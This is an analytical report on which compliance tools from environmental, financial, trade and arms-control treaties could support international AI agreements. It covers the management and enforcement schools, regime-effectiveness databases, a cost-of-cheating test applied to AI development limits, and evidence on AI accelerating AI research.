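# Which compliance tools from environmental, financial and trade regimes could hold up an AI agreement

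## What the compliance tools are and what AI agreements would ask of states

States have no government above them to enforce an international agreement, and in most fields no court can hear a case against a state unless that state consents. Treaties therefore include their own arrangements for keeping parties to their promises, often in a separate article on compliance. Compliance means that a party does what the treaty requires, even if the treaty fails to achieve its purpose. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention, whose parties kept to their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

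Proposals for AI agreements have revived interest in these arrangements. *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of case studies from Microsoft, which itself develops AI, examines the bodies that govern civil aviation, nuclear energy and cross-border finance as possible models. The regimes for aviation and finance can be called non-security regimes, meaning treaties or standing arrangements on subjects outside arms control and defence, such as pollution or trade.

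### Four families of tools

Facilitative tools, the gentlest kind, help a state that falls short to comply by giving it money, technology, training or extra time. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, richer countries help pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance. Reporting and review are more demanding because governments must describe what they have done and let others check it. For example, MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's expert committee on money laundering, sent legal, financial and law-enforcement assessors to the Isle of Man in its sixth round of evaluations.

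Listing puts a state on an official public list of those that fall short of a standard. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes such lists. Listing and published audits are reputational tools because they work by making a failure public. Trade measures restrict imports, exports or market access for states that stay outside an agreement or fail to comply with it. Participants in the Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds to keep their sale from funding rebel armies, trade rough diamonds only with one another.

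Arms control can go further. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that states are not secretly building nuclear facilities. If its board believes a state has broken its obligations, the board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which may freeze assets, restrict trade or authorise force. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe how this process worked with Iran. An opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, the agency inspected and found a violation, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one party can request a challenge inspection of another. The inspected state may not refuse, and the inspection can start within 12 hours of notification.

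Some arms treaties have no such powers. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors revealed it. So the difference lies more in powers than in subject. The four families of tools generally give no outsider the right to enter a laboratory against the government's wishes, and no central body the power to order every other state to act. The parties apply the tools themselves, with their own money, publicity and customs officers. Even a trade measure differs from a Security Council embargo, because the parties agree on it in advance, usually for the goods the agreement covers, and no permanent member of the Council can veto it.

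### The case for managing noncompliance

Lawyers and political scientists have long disputed whether such mild tools can hold states to a demanding promise. Chayes and Chayes wrote the classic statement of what became known as the management school.

Chayes and Chayes assume that states have a general propensity to comply with treaties, and they say openly that this is an assumption. They argue that nobody can show by counting that states nearly always keep their treaties, or that states break them whenever it suits their interests. Iraq, for example, respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and it is unclear how to score that record. They therefore choose the assumption that is more helpful for improving compliance. The view that states only follow their interests leads to military or economic sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and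 of doubtful effect.

They give three reasons why it is plausible. First, officials have little time to reassess whether each rule is worth following, so they follow the treaty by default, and anyone who proposes a violation has to persuade everyone else. Second, states choose their treaties, and years of negotiation within and between governments bring the text closer to what the parties can accept and sometimes change what they think they want. Third, a legal promise changes what an act means to other states. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in place, the United States would have responded with some limited military or political move. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have soured the whole relationship for years.

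If states mostly mean to comply, something else has to explain why they so often fall short. Deliberate breach does occur on this account, but rarely; Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations that turned up only forty interesting cases in which keeping an inconvenient commitment was seriously in doubt. More often the trouble is one of the following:

- **Ambiguity.** World trade rules forbade import quotas. The Nixon administration imposed none, but Japanese steelmakers "volunteered" to limit their sales to the United States. Lawyers could argue either side.
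- **Incapacity**, meaning want of money, skill, law or control over those within the state's territory. A treaty on air pollution binds governments, but the pollution comes from power stations and drivers, so each government has to pass laws, write regulations and find people to enforce them. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol only about half its members had fully reported their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals at issue. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.
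- **Time.** The 1991 START treaty gave Washington and Moscow seven years to cut their nuclear arsenals. A snapshot taken in the second year would tell little about either side's good faith.

Finally, treaty partners aim to keep noncompliance within acceptable bounds, much as police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the ABM Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the national territory. The United States argued with the Soviet Union about it for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the Soviet Union finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes accept that tolerance should shrink as the parties rely more on each other's compliance.

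On this view, a compliance article should provide for interpreting unclear rules, helping parties that lack capacity, and making conduct visible. The diagnosis is persuasive for the reporting failures under the ozone treaty, where someone asked why the reports were missing. As a claim about treaties in general, it rests on extensive experience but little measurement, and its starting assumption was chosen because it was useful, not because it had been tested.

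### The case for punishment

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept most of the facts, including that compliance is generally good and that states seldom punish one another for lapses, but they reject the inference that punishment is therefore unimportant.

They tell a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a neighbouring one that has cut nothing, and she counts wrong notes. Both orchestras play few, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the under-rehearsed orchestra may simply have chosen easier pieces. Similarly, a high rate of compliance with a treaty may only show that the rules were easy, because governments choose which treaties to make and rarely spend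 years negotiating rules that they expect the parties to break.

Correcting for this requires a measure of difficulty, and Downs and colleagues propose depth, the extent to which an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty, so they suggest estimating it from conditions at signing or from the trend before it. A treaty that requires a 30 percent cut in emissions is shallow if factories were about to make that cut anyway.

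They then connect depth with punishment through a model of two states that agree to lower their tariffs. Each does best if it keeps its own tariff high while the other lowers its tariff, and both do better with low tariffs than with high ones. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and the only thing that holds the treaty together is the prospect that cheating will bring the old tariffs back for a time. Suppose a state gets *C* in each period while both sides comply, *D* in the period when it cheats, and *N* in each period of punishment. If punishment lasts *T* periods, and a state values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, the standard condition for cheating not to pay is

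*D* − *C* ≤ (*C* − *N*)(δ + δ² + … + δ^*T*).

The left side is the temptation to cheat, and the right side is what the cheater later loses. As the treaty gets deeper, the temptation grows faster than the benefit of mutual compliance, so the length of punishment, *T*, has to rise. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95 and the starting tariffs at 100 percent. With those values, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5 percent tariff cut, but even permanent punishment supports a cut of no more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the payoffs they chose and should not be applied to any real treaty, but the need for longer punishment as treaties deepen is hard to avoid wherever cheating tempts each side in this way.

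They find that most treaties with little enforcement are shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and most of the reduction in CFC emissions came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, by contrast, states strengthened enforcement as the rules became deeper. Under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, but the rules that created the World Trade Organization made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

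They also reject the claim that violations are mostly accidental. After the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan launched a cruiser 20 percent over its announced size, and two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Excesses that large do not come from misreading a treaty. Rich countries also broke fishing agreements that they could easily have afforded to monitor. From 1954 to 1978, states limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal level. The parties then required separate ballast tanks, which port officials could check, and allowed ports to turn away or detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The management school also claims this success, with some justification, because the new rule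 made violations much easier to see. But violations became easier to see at the same time as ports gained the power to detain ships, so the case cannot show that either change would have been enough alone.

The enforcement argument has weaknesses too. The nuclear and conventional arms cuts agreed around the end of the Cold War were deep and had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues set these cases aside because, they argue, the Soviet system was collapsing and would have disarmed anyway. They may be right, but excluding the cases makes their theory harder to refute. They also concede that the argument "fizzles" if prisoners' dilemmas are uncommon in the fields that matter, and that their examples are prominent cases, not a representative sample. They count as punishment anything that outweighs the violator's gain, including unilateral trade retaliation, so their argument does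 not depend on an international enforcement body.

Later researchers have tested the two schools statistically. Writing on environmental law in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, Zaelke and Higdon (2021) hold that compliance improves more when one combines the logic of consequences (roughly, calculation) with the logic of appropriateness (a sense of what one ought to do). For someone drafting a single article, the practical point in the disagreement is that aid can cure incapacity but does little against defection, a deliberate breach by a party that was able to comply. One should expect more defection as obligations deepen.

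### Four sample obligations

An "AI agreement" could range from an exchange of information to a worldwide ban. Four sample obligations cover most of that range. Each concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) or compute (the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mainly from specialised chips).

**Reporting serious AI incidents.** A government would define what counts as serious, require companies to notify a national office, and pass the reports on to the other parties. The office might need a few dozen people, so the direct cost would be low. The obligation is also shallow, because it would change little about how anyone builds AI. Even so, states have a poor record of filing reports under all kinds of treaties, which Chayes and Chayes attribute to low priority and weak administration. AI incident reports are also more likely than figures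 for refrigerant sales to be embarrassing or to reveal something about a country's capabilities.

**Licensing and testing civilian frontier developers.** The government would need a regulator with the power to refuse or suspend a licence, and staff who can test advanced models. It would also have to decide who needs a licence. Most proposals use a threshold of training compute, with suggested figures from 10^21 to 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The parties would have to revise the threshold regularly, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The UK's AI institute has also warned that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Several leading companies already test their models for dangerous capabilities, so a duty to test would be fairly shallow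 for their home countries, while a duty to stop a profitable model after a bad result would be much deeper.

**Accounting for AI chips.** Each government would keep a register of large holdings of advanced chips, record sales and transfers, and compare its entries with manufacturers' figures and other governments' registers. Chips suit this better than software because they are physical goods with a concentrated supply chain. But most of those who buy, resell and smuggle chips are private parties, so a government may intend to comply and still fail to control them. Iraq's secret nuclear programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries had strong reasons to control such exports and more means than most to do so. The work would be heaviest for states that make chips or host large data centres, and for transit countries with overstretched customs services.

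**Keeping to a limit on frontier development.** The parties might cap training compute, or forbid systems beyond some level of capability until they agree on adequate safeguards. One proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A government would have to stop its own companies, and its own military and intelligence services, from building systems they would otherwise build. The administrative expense matters less than the profits and strategic advantages it would give up. This is by far the deepest obligation of the four, and a party that cheated while its rivals held back could gain a great deal. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, which would prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, therefore makes the treaty's stability depend on verifying that every party complies. Lack of capacity would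 also be a weak excuse where the state itself was the developer. Chayes and Chayes observe of the 1963 nuclear test ban that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing in the atmosphere, and any state can likewise refrain from training a very large model in a government laboratory.

### Where binding rules stand in late 2026

No treaty in force imposes any of these four obligations. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China, and only the European Union had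 ratified it (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*).

The Council of Europe (2024) convention would bring little enforcement even once in force. Each party must submit a report within two years of joining and further reports after that. A conference of the parties discusses problems, makes recommendations and helps to settle disputes amicably. The convention creates no public list of states that fail to comply, no trade measure and no fund for states that lack capacity.

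Other international efforts consist largely of voluntary commitments and broad principles. Contributors to Just Security, an online legal journal, point out that general international law already applies to AI. However, that law contains no licensing rules or chip registers. Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, published in the same journal.

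Anyone who takes up that call will find enforcement harder than it was for the existing convention. *Treaty-Following AI* names two likely obstacles to agreements on advanced AI: monitoring would intrude on how states direct their own AI agents, and promises to share the benefits of AI would need enforcing long after signature. The convention's negotiators avoided much of this trouble by narrowing its scope. They left out national defence, let parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and excluded most research on systems not yet available for use. A limit on frontier development would have to apply at that research stage.

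## Why some treaty problems are easier to solve than others

The argument between the management and enforcement schools depends partly on how often treaties deal with problems in which states can gain by cheating. Arild Underdal, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, has worked with colleagues since the 1990s to classify problems along these lines and test how well the classification predicts success. He led a research group on the question at the Centre for Advanced Study in Oslo, and the centre's *Explaining Regime Effectiveness* gives the group's two starting explanations for failure: either the problem was harder, or states attacked it with weaker institutions and less skill and energy.

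### Benign and malign problems

In a benign problem, the parties' interests largely align, so complying is either a small burden or a benefit to the party that complies. For example, ships benefit from sharing a common radio frequency for distress calls, and one that used a different frequency would only harm itself. In a malign problem, each party gains by breaking the rule while others keep it, or the benefits and burdens fall on different parties. Most real problems lie somewhere in between. According to Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Underdal and his colleagues place problems on this range by looking at the incentives of the underlying game, asymmetries and cleavages.

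Incentives are malign when the best choice for each state differs from the best choice for all of them together, as in the tariff model that Downs and colleagues use. A fleet on the high seas, for example, keeps the full value of every extra fish it catches, while everyone who fishes there shares the damage to the stock.

A problem is asymmetric when some states mainly cause it and others mainly suffer from it. For example, an upstream country saves money by letting its factories discharge waste into a river, and a downstream country pays for the cleanup. A mutual promise to stop polluting doesn't help, because the downstream country has no pollution of its own to give up in return. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues report in *Intergovernmental Institutions* that such problems are harder to negotiate than those in which every state both causes and suffers the harm. One solution is to pay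 the states causing the harm to stop. Under the 1911 fur seal treaty, Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to end their seal harvests completely, and the treaty worked for a time.

Cleavages, the lines along which the parties divide, are cumulative when the same states are on the same side of each one. If the states that would lose most from a ban are also the poorest, and also distrust the states proposing it, they lose on every issue and have nothing to trade. When cleavages cut across one another, a state that loses on one issue may gain on the next, so a bargain is easier to find.

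*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) describes how researchers turned these ideas into a score. Experts first rated how the parties saw the problem, from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign). The researchers then added points for asymmetry and cumulative cleavages, but only if that rating was 3 or higher. On this scale, an unequal division of costs can therefore raise the score only of problems already rated malign.

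Mitchell thinks that a single malignancy score leaves out the information a treaty designer most needs. He separates coordination problems (such as agreeing on radio frequencies), collaboration problems (such as managing a shared fishery) and upstream-downstream problems (such as river pollution). States should need careful monitoring for the fishery and the river but not for radio frequencies. They will tend to use sanctions in the fishery, where any party might cheat, and rewards on the river, where the polluter has to be persuaded to cooperate. Two problems could therefore have the same score but need opposite tools. This seems right, and it is a serious objection to relying on the score alone when drafting a compliance article.

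### The core model

A problem can also be hard because nobody understands it well. In Underdal's core model, uncertainty and malignancy both make a problem harder to solve, while the parties' problem-solving capacity makes it easier. Capacity has three parts. The first is the institutional setting, such as whether a majority can make decisions and how active the secretariat is. The second is the distribution of power between "pushers", who want strong rules, and "laggards", who resist them. The third is the skill and energy of the people who lead the effort. All these factors influence effectiveness, either directly or by changing how much the parties put under joint control.

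Effectiveness is harder to measure than compliance, because it involves comparing what happened with things that did not happen. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, describe a formula for it:

*E* = (*AP* − *NR*) / (*CO* − *NR*)

*AP* is actual performance under the regime (the treaty and the institutions around it), *NR* is what would have happened without the regime, and *CO* is the collective optimum, the best result the parties could have reached together. If emissions would have been 100 without a treaty, the best joint result was 60, and the parties reached 80, then *E* is (80 − 100) / (60 − 100), or 0.5.

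Both ends of this scale are hypothetical. Oran Young, another leading scholar of regimes, objected that the usual way of estimating *NR* assumes the worst case, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is, and that people will disagree about what counts as optimal. Hovi and colleagues accept some of his criticism but argue that empirical work need not wait until every conceptual issue is settled. The main test of Underdal's model used a simpler method, scoring each case separately on how much behaviour had improved compared with having no regime and how close the parties had come to the optimum. A treaty can therefore score well for improving behaviour even if the parties remain far from the optimum.

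### Two databases

That test was the Oslo-Seattle project, which covered 14 regimes. Twelve were environmental, including those for ozone, whaling and oil pollution from ships, and the other two dealt with satellite telecommunications and nuclear non-proliferation. Fourteen is too few for statistics, so the researchers split the regimes into components and into phases before and after major changes, which produced 44 cases, 37 of them usable. Specialists wrote case studies, and the team converted these into ordinal scores, which rank cases but don't show how far apart they are.

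The larger International Regimes Database covers 23 environmental regimes, divided into 92 elements. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently coded 80 of the elements, and one expert coded the other 12, for a total of 172 codings. The researchers measured compliance by multiplying a score for how far members conformed by a score for how much the regime caused them to conform. This partly answers the enforcement school's complaint that states get credit for obeying rules that don't require them to change their behavior.

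Both projects found that regimes often make a difference. *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young 2011) reports that regimes changed behaviour in half of the Oslo-Seattle cases and played a significant part in solving the problem in 35 percent.

The Oslo-Seattle researchers found a very large difference between easy and hard conditions. When a high-capacity system dealt with a non-malign and fairly well understood problem, they put the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour at 19 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. When a low-capacity system faced a malign problem and high uncertainty, the odds were 1 to 8, or about 11 percent. Improved behaviour does not necessarily mean that the problem was solved. All three conditions differ between these two extremes, so the figures cannot be used to separate their effects.

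### The surprises

Breitmeier and colleagues went back to both databases to separate the conditions. The table gives some of their average correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, after they controlled for one other factor at a time. A dash means they reported no figure.

| Factor | Oslo-Seattle: behaviour | Oslo-Seattle: problem-solving | Regimes Database: compliance | Regimes Database: problem change |
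|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Malignancy | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Selective incentives | 0.13 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Management approach | – | – | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Deep and dense rules | – | – | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Legally binding rules | – | – | 0.05 | −0.27 |

Regimes did badly in the Oslo-Seattle cases when a problem was both malign and poorly understood, a combination that Breitmeier and colleagues call "lethal". Malignancy alone was not decisive. Good knowledge softened the effect of conflicting interests, perhaps because a government that would rather not act loses its excuse once experts agree about the harm. The second database supports the finding only in part. Malignancy was a larger obstacle there, and its interaction with uncertainty was weaker, appearing in how far regimes helped to solve the problem but not in how far members complied.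 Better science may therefore help states deal with a malign problem without making them more likely to keep a rule they would like to break.

Young goes further and says that a regime's design often matters more than whether the problem is benign or malign. He contrasts the Atlantic tuna fishery, where generally friendly states have achieved little, with Antarctica, where leading states launched a successful regime at the height of the Cold War. These examples show that a hard setting need not prevent agreement. But they are weaker evidence about malignancy than they look, because friendly states can have badly conflicting interests in a fishery, and Cold War rivals can share an interest in keeping Antarctica out of their rivalry.

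Management and enforcement approaches did about equally well. Regression analysis, which estimates the effects of several factors at once, did not clearly show which was better, although most of the results leaned towards enforcement. An earlier book based on the same database concluded that neither approach could explain the pattern of compliance, and gave more weight to incentives, institutional design, the rule of law and legitimacy.

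Selective incentives, such as conditional aid and trade measures, reward or penalize individual parties according to what they do. They showed little effect, but the figures rest on between 24 and 34 cases. With 30 cases, a correlation of 0.13 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.47, so the incentives might have done slight harm or considerable good. This evidence is too weak to justify leaving them out of a treaty.

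Deeper and denser rules were associated with better compliance in both the correlations and the regressions, which doesn't fit the expectation that states keep only undemanding promises. But when Breitmeier and colleagues looked for combinations of conditions associated with good or bad results, the findings were mixed, and some combinations associated with high compliance had no deep rules. Avoiding very shallow rules seemed to matter more than having the deepest ones. The measure also combines how demanding the rules are with how many there are, and rules often become deeper as a regime matures. Parties that already comply may find it easier to agree on stricter rules, so compliance may lead to deeper rules rather than result from them.

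Legally binding rules had almost no association with compliance, and regimes that used them contributed less to solving the problem. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that states become more reluctant to bind themselves as the rules grow more demanding, though their own data only weakly support this.

The results on power depend on how researchers measure malignancy. In the Regimes Database, the correlation between having powerful pushers and better compliance was 0.53 where the parties' interests were most opposed and −0.14 where they largely agreed. This makes sense, since a strong coalition can add little when everyone already wants the rule. But the pattern reversed when the researchers measured malignancy by the incentive to defect instead of by how far interests clashed. Mitchell's warning about aggregate scores applies here, because two measures that sound almost the same gave opposite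 results.

### How far to trust the numbers

The samples contain fewer independent cases than they appear to. Two phases of the ozone regime share most of their members and much of their history, so they are not independent trials. When two experts score the same part of a whaling treaty, their scores are two opinions about one case. Ordinary significance tests assume more independence than this, so they make the results look more certain than they are.

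Expert scoring adds another difficulty. Where the two projects covered the same regimes, they largely agreed about malignancy but agreed less about power. In about 70 percent of the cases where their judgements differed, the Regimes Database put the pushers in a stronger position than the Oslo-Seattle team did. Hindsight may also bias the scores, because an expert who knows that the ozone treaty succeeded may remember the problem as easier than it looked to the negotiators.

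The most serious problem in comparing treaties is selection, because states design each treaty to suit the problem it addresses. Mitchell compares the Montreal Protocol with the convention on trade in endangered species, known as CITES. The ozone rules were easier to enforce because a limited number of factories made ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas millions of people could trade illegally in wildlife. This difference also influenced which enforcement provisions states wrote into each treaty and what role they gave companies and campaign groups in monitoring. If compliance differs, it is therefore hard to tell whether the treaty or the underlying problem was responsible.

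This problem seriously weakens the finding on management and enforcement. Patients in intensive care may do no better than patients on an ordinary ward, but that does not show that intensive care is useless, because hospitals send the sickest people there. Similarly, if states reserve sanctions for problems in which cheating is tempting, equal success rates could mean either that sanctions work well or that they make no difference. Controlling statistically for malignancy helps only to the extent that the malignancy score captures what the negotiators were responding to.

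Mitchell's remedy is to compare treaties on very similar problems, such as the high-seas tuna agreements, which deal with related species, a similar international fleet and a world market. Their negotiators still chose different measures. Some set quotas, others closed certain seasons or areas or set a minimum fish size, and they used both binding and non-binding rules. Because the problem left them some choice, researchers can compare how well each choice worked. Mitchell explains how to do this in his article but does not make the comparison there.

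Mitchell and colleagues note that most statistical studies of Europe's air pollution protocols find little effect on emissions, while case studies of treaties often find at least a moderate effect. This may be partly because statisticians measure the average effect across all members, while case researchers look for an effect on particular states. The most convincing evidence that a treaty works comes from important laggards that reduce their pollution when nothing else explains the reduction, since the states that pushed for the treaty would probably have improved anyway.

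Finally, Breitmeier and colleagues tested whether the core model could account for changes within regimes over time. It accounted for improvements fairly well but missed every fall in effectiveness in both databases, so this work offers very little explanation of why a functioning agreement breaks down.

The best-supported finding is that nearly every successful combination of conditions included good knowledge of the problem. This was true of all but one of the successful combinations in the Oslo-Seattle data and all of those in the Regimes Database. Some combinations rest on only two or three cases, but the finding holds in both databases, which were built differently.

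### Questions to ask of an obligation

The evidence suggests what a drafter should find out before choosing a compliance tool, but it is too limited to provide a formula for the choice. The questions below combine Mitchell's four categories of problem features (incentives, capacities, information and norms) with Underdal's concern with who wins, who loses and who has power. The questions apply to each obligation separately, because one treaty can contain both benign and malign obligations.

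1. What would a party gain by breaking the rule while the others kept it? If the answer is nothing, a clear common standard may be enough. If the gain is large, the parties need monitoring and some cost for cheating.

2. Do the states that bear the costs also receive the benefits? Where they do not, reciprocal promises will not hold, and the drafter should ask who could compensate the losers, as Russia and the United States did over fur seals.

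3. Do the parties divide in the same way on every issue? If so, adding an issue may create room for a bargain. Negotiators on biodiversity in the high seas included technology transfer and help with capacity partly to win over developing countries. But Young and Stokke (2020), in *Why is it hard to solve environmental problems?*, warn that too many issues can make a treaty impossible to agree or to run, while too few can leave out what matters.

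4. Could every party comply if it tried? States tend to choose money and training where they think the trouble is incapacity, and sanctions where they think it is incentives. A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong tool.

5. How well do the parties understand the harm, and how easily can they see what others are doing? Joint research addresses the first kind of ignorance and monitoring the second. A treaty may need both.

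6. How many actors have to change their behaviour, and which states must take part? A few factories are easier to watch than millions of traders. Five coastal states first tried to settle fishing in the central Arctic Ocean among themselves, then found that they needed China, Iceland, Japan, Korea and the European Union as well.

7. Do the most powerful states want the rule, or are they the ones it would restrain? Majority voting helps little unless the pushers can assemble a winning coalition.

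8. Does the rule build on an accepted norm or try to create one? Where a norm is already strong, states are likely to accept deeper obligations and less likely to break them.

9. How soon might the answers change? Young and Stokke count regimes that cannot adapt among the common forms of failure. An obligation tied to a fast-moving technology, such as a compute threshold, needs a procedure for revising it that does not require a new treaty each time.

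## Comparing the gain from cheating with the cost of being caught

A drafter can put the question of what a party would gain by cheating into a rough test. A government that weighs gains against losses will comply when

*G* < *p* × (*L* + *A* + *R*).

*G* is the gain from cheating, and *p* is the chance that the other parties detect the breach early enough for their response to make a difference. *L*, *A* and *R* are the trade, assistance and reputation the cheater then loses. *G*, *L*, *A* and *R* all have to be in the same unit.

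Downs and colleagues use a similar condition for a tariff treaty, but in their model all cheating is detected. Detection is much less certain with AI, so the test needs a separate term for the probability of being caught. The test also assumes that governments weigh the gains from cheating against the costs. Officials who follow treaties by default, as Chayes and Chayes describe, may comply even when the test fails. A failed test is therefore a warning that the treaty relies on habit or goodwill, rather than a prediction that a party will cheat.

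### A cheap obligation and a costly one

The numbers below are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. The first column describes a middle-income country that receives foreign help to run an office for AI incident reports. The second describes a rich country with its own frontier developers, which has promised to keep to a limit on development.

| | Filing incident reports | Keeping to a development limit |
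|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating, *G* | 2 | 100 |
| Trade lost, *L* | 0 | 120 |
| Assistance lost, *A* | 4 | 0 |
| Reputational cost, *R* | 3 | 10 |
| Total loss if caught | 7 | 130 |
| Expected loss if *p* is 0.5 | 3.5 | 65 |
| *p* above which complying pays | 0.29 | 0.77 |

With an even chance of detection, the first country complies, because its expected loss of 3.5 is greater than its gain of 2. Part of that loss is the assistance it would forfeit if caught. If donors stop paying for unrelated reasons, the country has only its reputation to lose, so its expected loss drops to 1.5 and it does better by cheating.

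In the costly case, assistance gives no leverage, because a country rich enough to build frontier systems receives no aid that others could withdraw. Reputation is too weak, since even if *R* tripled to 30, the expected loss would reach only 75. That leaves detection and trade. Raising *p* to 0.8 brings the expected loss to 104, just enough to deter cheating, but if the gain were above 130, no amount of monitoring would make compliance the better choice.

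*L* is also less certain than it looks, because other countries have to impose the trade losses and bear some of the cost. If the cheater sees only a 70 percent chance that they will do so, the expected trade loss falls from 120 to 84. The total expected loss is then 94, which is less than the gain even if detection is certain.

A country can't be punished by losing trade that it has already lost. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. They suggest that checking how buyers use the chips could replace some of these blanket bans. Relaxing export controls in return for verified compliance would give those countries trade that they could lose if caught cheating.

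### Who stands to gain

Under a development limit, *G* is close to zero for most governments, because no company on their territory could train a frontier model. Only a few governments have much to gain from cheating. Six companies signed the voluntary safety accord described in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The main Chinese developers in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. So few companies are easier to watch, but they have a great deal to lose from a limit and good access to their governments. Baker and colleagues note that technology lobbyists appear to have reversed a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict rules would hand America's advantage to China.

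Published figures on the size of that advantage are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. These figures need not conflict, because the percentages measure differences in scores while the nine months is a lag in time. A score gap can also shrink simply because a test has become too easy to separate the best models. Rankings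 change quickly too. ABC News reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

For a treaty, the present gap matters less than how it would change if one side slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part obtained from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If the second part is large, a Chinese developer that secretly broke a limit would find less to copy once American progress had slowed, so *G* would be smaller than the present gap suggests. *America First* goes further. It asserts that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could slow down alone. Inferring from the present gap that it could would be risky,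 since one scholar quoted by ABC News calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

### Whether a lead compounds

*G* would be far larger if a small lead could grow into a decisive one. This could happen if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI (recursive self-improvement). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry and gives it as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

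The most direct evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the change. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

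Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated what it would take to double overall progress (Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Capability depends on software and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of research varies with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore puts the present boost to labour at about tenfold, close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff informally report. If the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

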